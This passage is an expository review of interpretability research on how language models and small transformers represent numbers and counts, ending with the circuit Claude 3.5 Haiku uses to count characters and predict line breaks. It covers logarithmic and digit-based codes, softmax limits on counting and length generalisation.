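Cacioli did intervene, by adding a vector that pointed towards larger magnitudes. In an early layer of Llama, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, four times as much as random vectors did. In the layer where the logarithmic geometry was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random vectors. As in the vision transformer that counts to ten, the layer where a quantity is easiest to find need not be the layer where changing it affects the answer. However, Cacioli tested only one direction per layer, and later layers could use magnitude in a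 form that this vector did not change.

Llama and Mistral compared durations and distances at chance level, even though their representations of these quantities had a logarithmic geometry. The questions mixed units, and neither model represented equal quantities in different units as similar, so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the magnitudes. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version for this situation but did not run it.

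### The test for scalar variability

In theories of human number sense, a logarithmic scale and scalar variability can follow from the same assumptions. Suppose a system with limited capacity devotes more of its scale to more frequent numbers. If the frequency of a number n is proportional to 1/n, the best scale m(n) has a slope proportional to 1/n, so m(n) grows as ln n. If the noise on this scale is constant, the spread of estimates on the ordinary scale is proportional to n, which is scalar variability.

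Language models learn from text in which small numbers are also much more common. In a sample of web text, Cacioli found that the frequency of a number n was proportional to n^−0.77. But transformers have no energy budget or limit on firing rates that would impose a fixed amount of noise. If the logarithmic scale comes from the frequencies and the noise from biological limits, a language model could have the scale without the noise.

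Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, tested this with the earlier recordings from Llama, its base version and Mistral, and registered the hypotheses before analysing the spread. For each number, Cacioli measured the average distance V(n) of the five sentences' vectors from their mean and fitted

V(n) ∝ n^α.

In the study, scalar variability corresponds to α = 1. But α was negative in all 48 combinations of model and layer, so the vectors for larger numbers were slightly less spread out. Cacioli concludes that learning from text can produce the logarithmic geometry but not the noise found in biological systems.

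However, the prediction for a logarithmic scale should be α = 0, not α = 1. If a number's position is ln n and its spread there is proportional to n^α, its spread on the ordinary scale is proportional to n^(1+α). Constant noise on the logarithmic scale is therefore enough to produce scalar variability.

The last column of the table shows this conversion applied to the spread along the main axis on which the vectors vary with number. The calculation assumes that position along this axis closely follows the logarithm of the number.

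| Model | α, all dimensions | α, after removing average sentence effects | α, along the magnitude axis | Exponent on the ordinary scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −0.046 | −0.009 | −0.189 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −0.042 | −0.007 | −0.210 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B base | −0.031 | −0.005 | −0.085 | 0.92 |

After this conversion, the spread still grows with the number, though somewhat less than proportionally. The study partly separates the two properties, because the spread along the logarithmic scale is not constant. But it doesn't show that the models' noise changes with number in the opposite direction to people's.

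It is also doubtful that the study measured noise. A person's estimates vary when they see the same display again, but a transformer produces essentially the same vector each time it processes the same sentence. Cacioli used the spread over five sentences as a stand-in for noise, but this spread reflects how context changes a numeral's representation. Removing each sentence's average effect brought α close to zero. The consistent sign is also weaker evidence than 48 independent results would be, because neighbouring layers share most of their activity and two of the models are versions of Llama.

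Cacioli suggests that context explains the pattern. The spread for a number correlated at about 0.84 with its frequency in text, and common numbers appear in more varied contexts. But common numbers are also mostly small, so the correlation does not separate the effect of frequency from that of magnitude.

Whether human number estimates follow Weber's law is also open to question. Testolin and McClelland (2020), in *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, reexamined data from two studies that others had cited as prototypical evidence for the law. We also can't conclude how models represent counts from a result about numerals. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, tuning curves for the number of characters in a line do widen as the count grows.

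### Digits and waves

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when Llama 3 8B added several numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often in the tens or hundreds place. If a model worked only with approximate magnitudes, most of its arithmetic errors would instead be near misses. When the model compared two numbers that differed in one digit, it was right 94% of the time if the digit was in the units place, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. Under Weber's law, a difference in the hundreds should have been by far the easiest to judge.

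Levy and Geva therefore trained probes to decode each digit t as a point on a circle,

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)),

which puts 9 next to 0. These probes recovered every digit of a number correctly 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. A probe that placed the whole number on one circle was right less than 1% of the time. To test whether Llama used the digit code, the researchers moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, for example. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. The digit code affects the answer, but Llama probably also holds the number in another form.

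Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found wave patterns in the embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents each token. They trained a probe that matches each embedding to a pattern of sines and cosines. It identified numbers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly in most of the models, including numbers left out of its training, and did better than linear and logarithmic probes. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, which was good at arithmetic even though its embeddings had little of this pattern. In a small version of Llama 3, they adjusted the embeddings of the four numbers that the probe had misidentified, and the error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

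A model can have a wave pattern in its number embeddings without having a usable code for numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 even in a plain tally of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of language network, had a stronger peak at 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear probe could read a number's last digit well from the transformer's embeddings but no better than chance from the LSTM's. The LSTM's embeddings varied so much among numbers with the same last digit that this variation hid the differences between digits.

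### Several codes in one vector

A model can represent numbers with a magnitude scale and periodic components at the same time. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described the vector for a number as a combination of a straight line and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They replaced the vectors in GPT-J with this approximation and measured how far it restored the correct answer to an addition problem. The approximation had 86% of the original vector's effect, the circles alone had 82%, and a curve with no periodic part had 37%. They found similar structure in Llama 3.1 8B.

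This combination explains why different methods detect different codes. If the magnitude scale m(n) and the circles occupy separate directions, the squared distance between two numbers is

d² = (m(n₁) − m(n₂))² + Σ 2r_T² × (1 − cos(2π(n₁ − n₂)/T)),

where r_T is the radius of the circle with period T. A circle can add at most 4r_T², however far apart the numbers are. Over a wide range, the magnitude term can therefore dominate a similarity analysis even if the circles carry the exact digits.

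Cacioli's choice of numbers makes the circles even harder to detect. Of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards, all but the number 15 are multiples of 10. Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 each place those 16 multiples at a single point, so these circles add nothing to the distances between them. The good fit of the logarithm is therefore weak evidence against a periodic code. Cacioli planned to test separately for a periodic code only if the logarithm and similar scales fitted poorly, and so never ran that test.

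The choice of method can also change the apparent shape of the magnitude scale. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the steps between successive powers of ten grow along a single direction in a model's activity. Each step is the same size as the last on a logarithmic scale, a growth factor of 1, and ten times larger on a linear one. In Mistral, the factor was 1.05 along the direction in which the vectors varied most, but about 15, with a large margin of error, along a direction chosen to predict the numbers themselves. The second method can hide the compression because its direction is chosen to match the numbers' ordinary values. The first method gave factors from 0.54 to 1.33 across six models, which broadly supports a compressed scale.

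Some of the disagreement is only about words. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained their probes to predict log₂ n, so they found a linear encoding of the number's logarithm, which agrees with Cacioli's geometry. The probes came within 1% of the true number less than half the time, which suggests that exact arithmetic relies on something other than this encoding. Their patching experiment suggests that it relies on the digits. When Mistral added 5678 and 1234, replacing the activity at the first digit of 5678 with the activity for a 9 raised the answer by exactly 4,000.

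These codes would produce different errors when a model reports a count. An imprecise count should lead to near misses. An answer that is wrong by exactly 10 or 100 would instead suggest that the model had an adequate count but converted it to digits incorrectly.

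## Small transformers trained to count: which circuits can form

A transformer uses attention to combine the items in a list, but standard attention averages their vectors instead of adding them. The lists "a b" and "a b a b" have the same average, although the second contains twice as many of each letter. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a layer with no information about position therefore gives the same output for both lists, so it can work out the proportion of each letter but not the number. A network may therefore lack a counting circuit because its design rules one out or because training did not produce one.

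Researchers can tell these cases apart in networks small enough to analyse by hand. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, used the histogram task, in which the network reports how often each token occurs in the list. For A B D D B B, the right output is 1 3 2 2 3 3. They worked out weights that solve the task exactly, then trained one-layer networks of many sizes to see which learned it. Most lists had ten tokens from an alphabet of 32. Three sizes matter: the alphabet size T, the embedding size d (the number of dimensions in each token's vector) and the MLP width p (the number of hidden neurons in the MLP).

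### Comparing tokens or taking an inventory

In relation-based counting, attention compares the current token with every other token. The simplest version has a reference token at the start of the list. If d is at least T, the token vectors can all have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. The reference token's vector r is their sum.

Take one of the Bs in the example. Its attention score is 1 for the reference token and for each of the three Bs, and 0 for the other letters. Attention adds up the vectors weighted by these scores, and the residual stream contributes B's own vector, so the result is r + 3B + B. Its projection onto r is

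r·r + 3(r·B) + r·B = T + 3 + 1.

Only the 3 depends on the count. A single hidden neuron can subtract the rest, and the output layer then selects the answer.

Standard attention also applies the softmax function, which converts the scores s into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_i).

The reference token's weight then depends on how many tokens match, so the MLP block can compute the count from it. Behrens and colleagues found this mechanism in a trained network with only two hidden neurons. When they fed its MLP block artificial mixtures of vectors, the predicted count changed with the reference token's share of the mixture and hardly depended on which other tokens it contained.

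Without a reference token, this method fails with softmax. The attention weights always add up to 1, so any component that all the token vectors share comes out of attention unchanged, whatever the count. Trained networks of this kind came close to 100% accuracy only when d and p were both at least about as large as the alphabet.

Those networks use inventory-based counting, in which the MLP block does the comparing. In the simplest version, attention gives each of the L tokens in the list a weight of 1/L, so the mixture contains every token in proportion to its frequency. The MLP block has one hidden neuron for each token in the alphabet. The neuron for token t computes

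ReLU(share of t in the list + own − 1),

where own is 1 if t is the current token and 0 otherwise, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. At a B in the example, the neuron for B has the value 3/6 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. The neuron for D has 2/6 − 1, which is negative and becomes zero. Only the neuron for B is active, and a value of 0.5 in a list of six means three Bs. The same value in a list of twelve would mean six, so this version works only because all the lists have the same length.

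| Attention | Method | Size that is sufficient | Accuracy of a trained example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares tokens, with a reference token | Relation-based | d ≥ T, p ≥ 1 | 99.9% (d = 45, p = 2) |
| Compares tokens, no reference token | Inventory-based | d ≥ T, p ≥ T | 99.47% (d = 32, p = 32) |
| Same weights for every list | Inventory-based | d ≥ T, p ≥ T | 100% (d = 64, p = 64) |

All three networks in the table use softmax. Behrens and colleagues could not determine whether networks large enough for both methods used one of them or a mixture of the two.

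### Why large counts become harder to distinguish

Suppose attention ignores tokens that don't match, and the reference token shares it equally with n matching tokens. The reference token's weight is then

1/(n + 1).

The weight is 0.500 for one match and 0.333 for two, a difference of 0.167. For 20 and 21 matches, the weights are 0.0476 and 0.0455, a difference of about 0.002. To tell 20 matches from 21, the rest of the network has to detect a difference 77 times smaller than the one between one match and two.

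A network like this would make more mistakes with larger counts, which resembles the ratio-dependent error of the approximate number system. But the network loses resolution because softmax divides a fixed total among more tokens, not because of noise.

The errors need not follow Weber's law either, which would have them grow in proportion to the count. If later layers can read the weight only to within a fixed amount ε, the uncertainty in the count is about ε(n + 1)², so it grows roughly with the square of the count. It grows roughly in proportion to the count only if the imprecision is a fixed percentage of the weight, as is roughly true of floating-point rounding.

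The trained relation-based network did the reverse, giving less attention to matching tokens than to different ones, so the reference token's weight should rise with the count. In an extreme version with ten tokens, where matching tokens get no attention, that weight would be 1/(11 − n). It would rise by 0.011 from a count of 1 to 2 and by 0.5 from 9 to 10, so small counts would be harder to tell apart than large ones. Softmax therefore doesn't inevitably produce errors that grow with the count.

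A network can also make the steps more even by giving the reference token more weight. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a text. If the reference token gets γ times as much attention as one space, its share in a text made up of n spaces is γ/(n + γ). With γ = 100, the step from 1 to 2 is 0.0097 and the step from 20 to 21 is 0.0069. The steps are now similar, but the first is much smaller than before. For a linear readout to round to the right count for lengths up to L, γ has to grow roughly with L². The readout then has to scale steps of about 1/L² up to about 1. Without softmax or other normalisation, this problem disappears because each space adds an equal step.

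### How large the network has to be

When the alphabet is larger than the embedding size, the token vectors cannot all be at right angles, so each token contributes a little to the counts of others. Let M be the largest overlap between any two token vectors. In the inventory method, a token that occurs k times in a list of L tokens gets a reading, after multiplying by L, between

k − M(L − k) and k + M(L − k).

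The network can tell a count of k from a count of k + 1 if the ranges for the two counts do not meet. The hardest case is k = 1, which requires the overlap M between token vectors to be less than 1/(2L − 3), where L is the length of the list. For a list of ten tokens, M must be below 1/17. A known limit on how far apart vectors can be implies that an alphabet of 32 tokens then needs at least 29 dimensions, so this method saves at most three dimensions compared with using one per token.

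Other designs work with much more overlap. If attention and the MLP block both compare tokens, the overlap is squared in the calculation, so the overlap itself can be as large as 1/3. Softmax can reduce its effect further by giving non-matching tokens almost no weight. For both designs, Behrens and colleagues' formulas give eight dimensions for an alphabet of 32, although they report seven. In the squared case, the smallest solution they could construct had 12 dimensions.

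Trained networks with small embeddings and no softmax tended to overcount, as expected if other tokens add to the count. Their counts were imprecise, but they still combined the right information. At a list length of 30, networks performed far worse than the constructions allow, and training did not find a counting circuit even in networks large enough to hold one. Behrens and colleagues kept the amount of training the same and suspect that longer lists make the task much harder to learn.

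Yehudai and colleagues studied a similar task, in which the network reports how often the last token occurs. They also found an inventory solution that is exact when d is at least T, but when T is at least 2d, it makes errors of at least the order of √L on some lists. Their alternative resembles relation-based counting. The last token attends only to the n occurrences of itself, so each receives 1/n of the attention, and the MLP block converts 1/n to n. They proved that an MLP block needs a width proportional to L to do this conversion accurately.

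Behrens and colleagues needed only a single hidden neuron because their network has a separate output for each possible count and selects the one with the highest score, whereas Yehudai and colleagues' network has to produce the count as one number. Having separate outputs means the network only has to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable, but its output layer grows with the largest count. Shaffy and colleagues found another drawback when they trained networks with separate outputs. The smallest gap between the highest score and the next one fell from about 10⁻³ at a maximum length of 100 to 10⁻⁶ at 1,000. Language models also choose among separate outputs, so they resemble these networks when numerals are single tokens.

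For networks of any depth, Yehudai and colleagues derived a more general limit. Consider a list of N copies of one token, followed by a final token that is either the same or different. The right answer changes by about N, so if two tokens have similar vectors, the network has to amplify a small difference enormously. Their bound on the error is

error ≥ N/2 − K × R / (T^(1/d) − 1),

where R is the maximum length of the token vectors and K limits how strongly the whole network can amplify differences. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that a large vocabulary makes exact counting practically unlearnable. But two vectors of length R can never be more than 2R apart, and the formula improves on this obvious limit only if T exceeds 2^d. With even 64 dimensions, that would take more than 10¹⁹ tokens. For realistic models, the argument shows that amplification has to grow with the length of the list,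 but says little about vocabulary.

A stricter result applies to one-layer networks that report the count of the most frequent token. If neither half of a list contains repeats, the answer is 2 when the halves share a token and 1 when they do not. The final position gets information about the first half only through attention, which carries a limited amount. The product of the embedding size, the number of attention heads and the bits of precision must therefore grow with the smaller of the list length and the alphabet size. Below that limit, no choice of weights works, however large the MLP block. The proof does not extend to deeper networks, which can spread the computation over many positions.

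*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can express any yes-or-no property defined by polynomial inequalities between token counts, such as whether the square of the number of a's exceeds the number of b's. But a network that can compare counts this way does not necessarily output an exact count.

In Yehudai and colleagues' experiments, networks trained from scratch made larger errors as the vocabulary grew. Larger embeddings, more layers and more attention heads delayed this decline in performance. Their abstract describes a sharp drop where the vocabulary size passes the embedding size, but their reported results show a steady decline. The task also changed as the vocabulary grew. With 100 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 512, the average token occurs only 0.2 times, so it becomes hard to do better than guessing.

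### Counting beyond the training range

A network may correctly count every list of the lengths it was trained on without having learned a general method. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained networks on up to 50 items and tested them on 51 to 100. They added the sequence from 1 to 100 to the training data because a network cannot output "73" if it has never seen that numeral. Transformers with two or four layers learned to reproduce the sequence perfectly but still scored 0% on counts above 50.

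They then gave each list a starting number. After "20", for example, the network had to label the next three items 21, 22 and 23. This let it practise every numeral up to 100 without seeing more than 50 items. In another task the count restarted after every ten items, so longer lists needed no new numerals. The table gives accuracy beyond the training range for the best of five training runs. For several networks, typical runs were often much worse.

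| Network | Layers | Counting from a given start | Restarting after every ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| S4 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Mamba | 4 | 97.5% | 16.6% |
| RWKV-v6 | 4 | 93.8% | 12.8% |
| Transformer, rotary positions | 4 | 98.9% | 11.8% |
| Transformer, learned positions | 4 | 51.9% | 100% |

The first five are recurrent networks, which process tokens in order and update an internal state at each step. Three of them (S4, Mamba and RWKV-v6) simplify the update so that training can run in parallel. Chang and Bisk suspect that this simplification explains why Mamba and RWKV-v6 generalised less well than the older designs.

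The two transformers differ in how they represent position, and each succeeded at only one of the tasks. The one with learned positions seems to solve the restarting task by subtracting the position of the first item from the current position, ignoring multiples of ten. This works because every item occupies one position, but it would fail if other tokens came between the items. The transformer with rotary positions, which build relative distance into the attention scores, failed on test lists four times as long as those in training. Chang and Bisk know of no general method that a transformer could be using for that task.

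In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) found a related difference between recurrent networks and transformers at lengths within the training range. The networks added lists of numbers and gave the remainder after division by a fixed number. Training recurrent networks on one length improved their performance at others. It helped transformers little and sometimes made them worse, which suggests that they learned a separate solution for each length. A transformer that is accurate at several lengths may therefore have several counting circuits.

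Recurrent transformers can also fail to learn a general method. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), transformers that applied the same layers repeatedly learned to follow 2 to 10 changes of state. The best reached 35.1% accuracy on sequences of 20 to 40 changes, while much larger transformers of fixed depth scored 0%.

### Keeping a count or recomputing it

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked inside both kinds of network as they did a matching task. The network saw 1 to 20 item tokens, never a numeral, and then a signal, after which it had to produce the same number of response tokens and stop. All the networks they analysed were over 99% accurate.

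Recurrent networks can solve this task with a single number that rises with each item and falls with each response until it reaches zero. To test whether they do, Grant and colleagues searched for a few directions in the network's activity that encoded the count, then copied the activity along those directions from one run into another. When items and responses were different tokens, the networks mostly continued as if the count had changed to the copied value. The copying failed more often for larger counts, so the count variable was not perfectly discrete. This too resembles human number judgment, but the networks had also practiced more with small numbers.

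The count was spread over many neurons. In one small LSTM, two neurons tracked the count closely, but copying only their activity changed the output as predicted in 39.9% of trials. When items and responses were the same token, the first search method worked poorly, while a more flexible one succeeded in over 95% of trials. But the flexible method fitted a program with two separate counts about as well, so it could not show which program the networks had learned.

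The two-layer transformers worked differently. Grant and colleagues replaced the whole residual stream vector at the current position, after the first layer, with one from another run. In 96.4% of trials, the network continued as it would have without the replacement, so it had not stored a running count there. It seems to have computed the count afresh at every step from all the earlier tokens, adding 1 for each item and subtracting 1 for each response. Some of the networks also relied partly on position.

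Few counting circuits can form in a shallow transformer. In a running count, each position needs the total from the position before it, and attention can only read totals that an earlier layer has finished computing. Each further item therefore takes another layer, so a two-layer model cannot count to 20 this way, though a large model has more layers and can count further. The limit applies only to this step-by-step method, because attention can also combine all the items at once.

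Recomputing the count also makes the circuit easy to miss. The network solves the task almost perfectly, but patching only the current position after the first layer has almost no effect.

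## Claude 3.5 Haiku and line breaks: a count the model uses

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, learned to count characters although nobody set it that task. In much of the text that language models learn from, such as source code, email archives and court rulings, lines break before they exceed a fixed width. To predict the next token in such text, a model has to work out when the line is full, but its input includes neither the page layout nor the length of each token.

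In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Haiku predicts line breaks, from its first layer to its output. Their study is the fullest account so far of a language model that computes a count and uses it. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

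### One line break, step by step

The main example is a sentence wrapped at 50 characters. Its last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word should be "aluminum". A second version changes the atomic number to 50, so the next word should be "tin".

| Quantity | "aluminum" | "tin" |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in the line so far | 42 | 42 |
| Line width | 50 | 50 |
| Characters remaining | 8 | 8 |
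| Next word, with the space before it | 9 | 4 |
| Right prediction | line break | "tin" |

Haiku adds up token lengths to count the characters in the current line, infers the line width from earlier lines, and compares the two to find the remaining space. It then combines that space with the length of the word it would otherwise produce to determine whether the word fits. In one example, that word is "aluminum", which is one character too long, so the line break should come first.

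The width is less certain than the table suggests. The two full lines before this one have 49 and 47 characters, and the next word did not fit on either, so the width must be between 49 and 52. At 51 or 52, "aluminum" would fit. Haiku gives the line break a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how Haiku combines several earlier lines to estimate the width.

The researchers found these quantities with a dictionary of features. Features are directions in the model's activity, and an automated method picks them out because each is active on only a few inputs. The researchers had first tried probes and patching alone, with little success. Their probes looked for a mixture of token position and line width, which Haiku does not represent cleanly, and they had not expected the model to store the width only at newlines, the tokens that end lines. If they had stopped there,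 they might have concluded that the circuit did not exist.

### A count on a curve

Ten features respond to the character count. Each is active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and overlaps with its neighbours, so about two are active at any count. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activity after layer 2 (numbering layers from 0) for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 average vectors lie along a twisting curve. Six directions account for 95% of their variance, and combining the ten features reproduces the curve closely.

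A straight line would be a simpler code, but with 150 counts to distinguish, either the vectors for large counts would become very long or neighbouring counts would be too close together. Transformers also rescale their vectors to a standard length before using them, which removes most of the differences along a line. Giving each count its own direction would make neighbouring counts easy to tell apart, but it would take up 150 dimensions. This code would also tolerate errors badly, because the vector for 42 would be no more similar to the vector for 43 than to the one for 143.

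A curve also makes it easier to compare two numbers. Attention compares vectors by their dot product. If the count i and the width k were positions on straight lines, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing and has no peak where the two match. If they are points on a circle at angles θ_i and θ_k, the dot product is

cos θ_i cos θ_k + sin θ_i sin θ_k = cos(θ_i − θ_k),

which is highest when the count equals the width. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, and the additional bends give it room for more distinguishable positions.

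These bends produce a ripple in the similarities. The vector for a count resembles those of its neighbours, points away from those somewhat further off, and slightly resembles those further still. Gurnee and colleagues showed that ripples appear when vectors that should resemble only their neighbours are fitted as closely as possible into a few dimensions. But the ripples may have another origin, since *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows mathematically that symmetry in the statistics of text can produce wave-shaped components.

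The single curve is also a simplification, because it averages over line widths. Some of Haiku's features respond to the same counts, but more strongly when lines are wide or nearly full. *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds* (2026) reproduced the geometry in two open models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and treated it as a surface on which both position and line width vary.

The count is less precise than one of the study's figures suggests. A linear probe trained after layer 1 reaches an R² of 0.985, which means that it accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the count. Probes trained to choose among the 150 possible counts have a root mean squared error of 5 characters. These results agree. Counts spread evenly from 1 to 150 have a standard deviation of about 43, so an R² of 0.985 leaves a typical error of

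43 × √(1 − 0.985) ≈ 5.3 characters.

With normally distributed errors of 5 characters, a model would judge about 42% of the time that "aluminum" fits. The count is therefore too imprecise at this stage for the hardest cases. It becomes more precise over the next two layers, but the study does not report the error there.

### How attention heads build the count

Haiku uses the previous newline as a fixed point of comparison, like the reference token in the small counting networks. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the idea with a single attention head, one of several units in a layer that each distribute attention in their own way. Each token since the newline receives a share α of the head's attention, and the newline keeps the rest. If the newline adds nothing to the output and every other token adds a vector proportional to its length ℓ, the output after j tokens is proportional to

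α × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_j),

which is α times the character count. This head would run out of attention after 1/α tokens, and its outputs would all lie on a straight line.

Haiku's heads are cruder, and each does part of the counting. For about four tokens after a newline, one head in layer 0 attends only to the newline, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20. The head then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. Once it no longer attends to the newline, its output favours a count of about 40, or roughly eight tokens of five characters each. If those tokens are short, the output shifts towards 10 to 35, and if they are long, it shifts towards higher counts.

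Other heads make this switch earlier or later. The output of each layer 0 head lies nearly on a straight line, but because the heads switch at different points, their sum is curved. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 refine this estimate, and eleven heads from the two layers together reach 0.97. The MLP blocks contribute much less. The method resembles estimation more than counting, since it starts from the number of tokens and an average token length, then makes corrections.

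### Comparing the count with the width

An attention head converts the current token's vector into a query and each earlier token's vector into a key, then attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. At "called", the query carries the count of 42, and the key at the previous newline carries the line width. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means identical directions. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights rotate one curve onto the other, raising their maximum cosine similarity to about 1.

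The rotation is slightly offset, so each count aligns with a line width a few characters larger. On the circle, adding an angle φ changes the dot product to cos(θ_i + φ − θ_k), which peaks when the width exceeds the count by the amount φ represents. The head therefore attends to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

One such head is not enough to distinguish every count, because its output can be similar for different counts, as one head's is when 5 and when 17 characters remain. Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. In one set, the first head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's when 10 to 20 remain, and the third's when 5 to 15 remain. The sum of their outputs separates all these counts along a curve in two dimensions.

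Near the end of the model, Haiku represents the remaining space and the length of the next token in directions almost at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the token fits from cases where it does not. Gurnee and colleagues placed such a boundary using average activity and tested it on individual tokens. Given one position where a line break was due and one where it was not, the boundary would rank them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors arise because Haiku does not always predict the right next word.

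### Testing whether the model uses the count

In the vision transformer that counts to ten, a probe could read the count from patches that no longer affected the answer. To test whether Haiku uses its count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count directions from an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a newline, but not otherwise.

They also replaced the count at the end of the "aluminum" example. If x is the original activity and μ_c is the average activity at a count of c, the new activity is

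x − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

They made this change in three neighbouring early layers at the last two tokens, adjusting the earlier token's count to match. Changing activity in only the curve's six directions altered whether Haiku broke the line. The same kind of substitution worked for the number of characters remaining. These are strong tests because the text stayed the same and only the model's internal count changed.

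Another experiment used knowledge of the circuit to predict an error. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@", which mark sections in lists of changes to source code. When Gurnee and colleagues put "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line lengths, these heads attended to it and the model failed to predict the line break. They then tried 180 other two-character strings. The line break usually remained the most likely prediction, and most of the strings that strongly disrupted it looked like code or punctuation between items. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

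When the researchers asked Haiku directly which of two texts was shorter, "@@" misled it again. Its choice depended on the length of the text after the marker, which suggests that it measured from the wrong starting point. In this kind of error, the circuit works and its count reaches the answer, but the count covers the wrong stretch of text. This differs from a missing circuit, an imprecise count or a readout failure.

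### Place cells and widening ranges

Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells, nerve cells that fire when an animal is in a particular location. They compare the features for remaining characters to boundary cells, which fire at particular distances from a wall. In each case, many cells or features with overlapping ranges represent one continuous quantity. But a dictionary that allows only a few features to be active at once tends to divide any curve into overlapping pieces. Dictionaries of three sizes produced very similar ranges, so the division is at least not arbitrary.

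Place cells are physical cells, whereas a feature is a direction that may involve many of a network's units. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a closer parallel in Gemma 3 4B, where seven of eight features with clear peaks at particular line positions closely followed the response of a single MLP neuron. These features were in layer 20, though, while Haiku builds its count in the first layers, mostly with attention.

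Haiku's features for larger counts also respond over wider ranges, as number-selective neurons do in animals and people. The classification probes' response ranges widen in the same way, so the effect is not an artifact of the dictionary used to extract the features. But Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether the widths grow in proportion to the count, as scalar variability requires.

The task gives no obvious reason for the widening, because one character matters as much at the end of a long line as at the end of a short one. The widening may come from how Haiku builds the count. If each token's length adds an independent error, the total error grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a line four times as long has twice the error, compared with four times the error under scalar variability. Haiku may also represent large counts less precisely because they are rarer, since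 only wide lines reach them. The resemblance to biological neurons is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Whether a natural task makes a clear circuit

Gurnee and colleagues suggest the circuit may be so clear because Haiku performs the task well, but their study could not test this because it did not include a task Haiku performs badly for comparison. They recommend studying tasks that are common in a model's training text instead of tasks researchers find interesting. Haiku's weights are not public, so later researchers turned to open models.

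T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) studies several model families on text wrapped at 150 characters. The accuracy in the table is the share of line ends where the model's top prediction contained a newline. For two models, only the range for the whole family is available.

| Model | Accuracy at line ends | Best linear probe (R²) | Layer of that probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
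| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (family) | 0.491 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (family) | 0.363 | 6 |

Results from GPT-2 support the suggestion, because it predicts line breaks poorly and its average vectors form a much less orderly curve. Model size does not explain the difference, since the largest GPT-2 model scored 19.7%, far below the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech attributes the gap to how much formatted text the models saw in training, but did not test this by varying the training data.

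The two Pythia models fit this pattern less well. Accuracy rises from 36% to 64% between them, but the probe does slightly worse on the larger model. For counts up to 150, both R² values correspond to typical errors of about 22 characters, which is too imprecise for a model to reliably break the line at the right word. The accuracy figure does not penalise breaks predicted too early, so it may overstate the larger model's ability. If it does not, that model must have a better count than the linear probe detects. Either way, a count that is easier to decode does not explain the improvement. The larger model may be better at inferring the line width or comparing it with the count, but T-Tech only used probes and did not intervene on either model.

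The comparison step also appears in a larger model and in less natural tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences with a set number of words. For lengths up to 10 words, the model was almost always correct, and at 24 words its median error was just under 4. Three heads in layer 18 respond at different, overlapping distances from the end. As in Haiku, their weights align the current position with the target length, and the similarities ripple.

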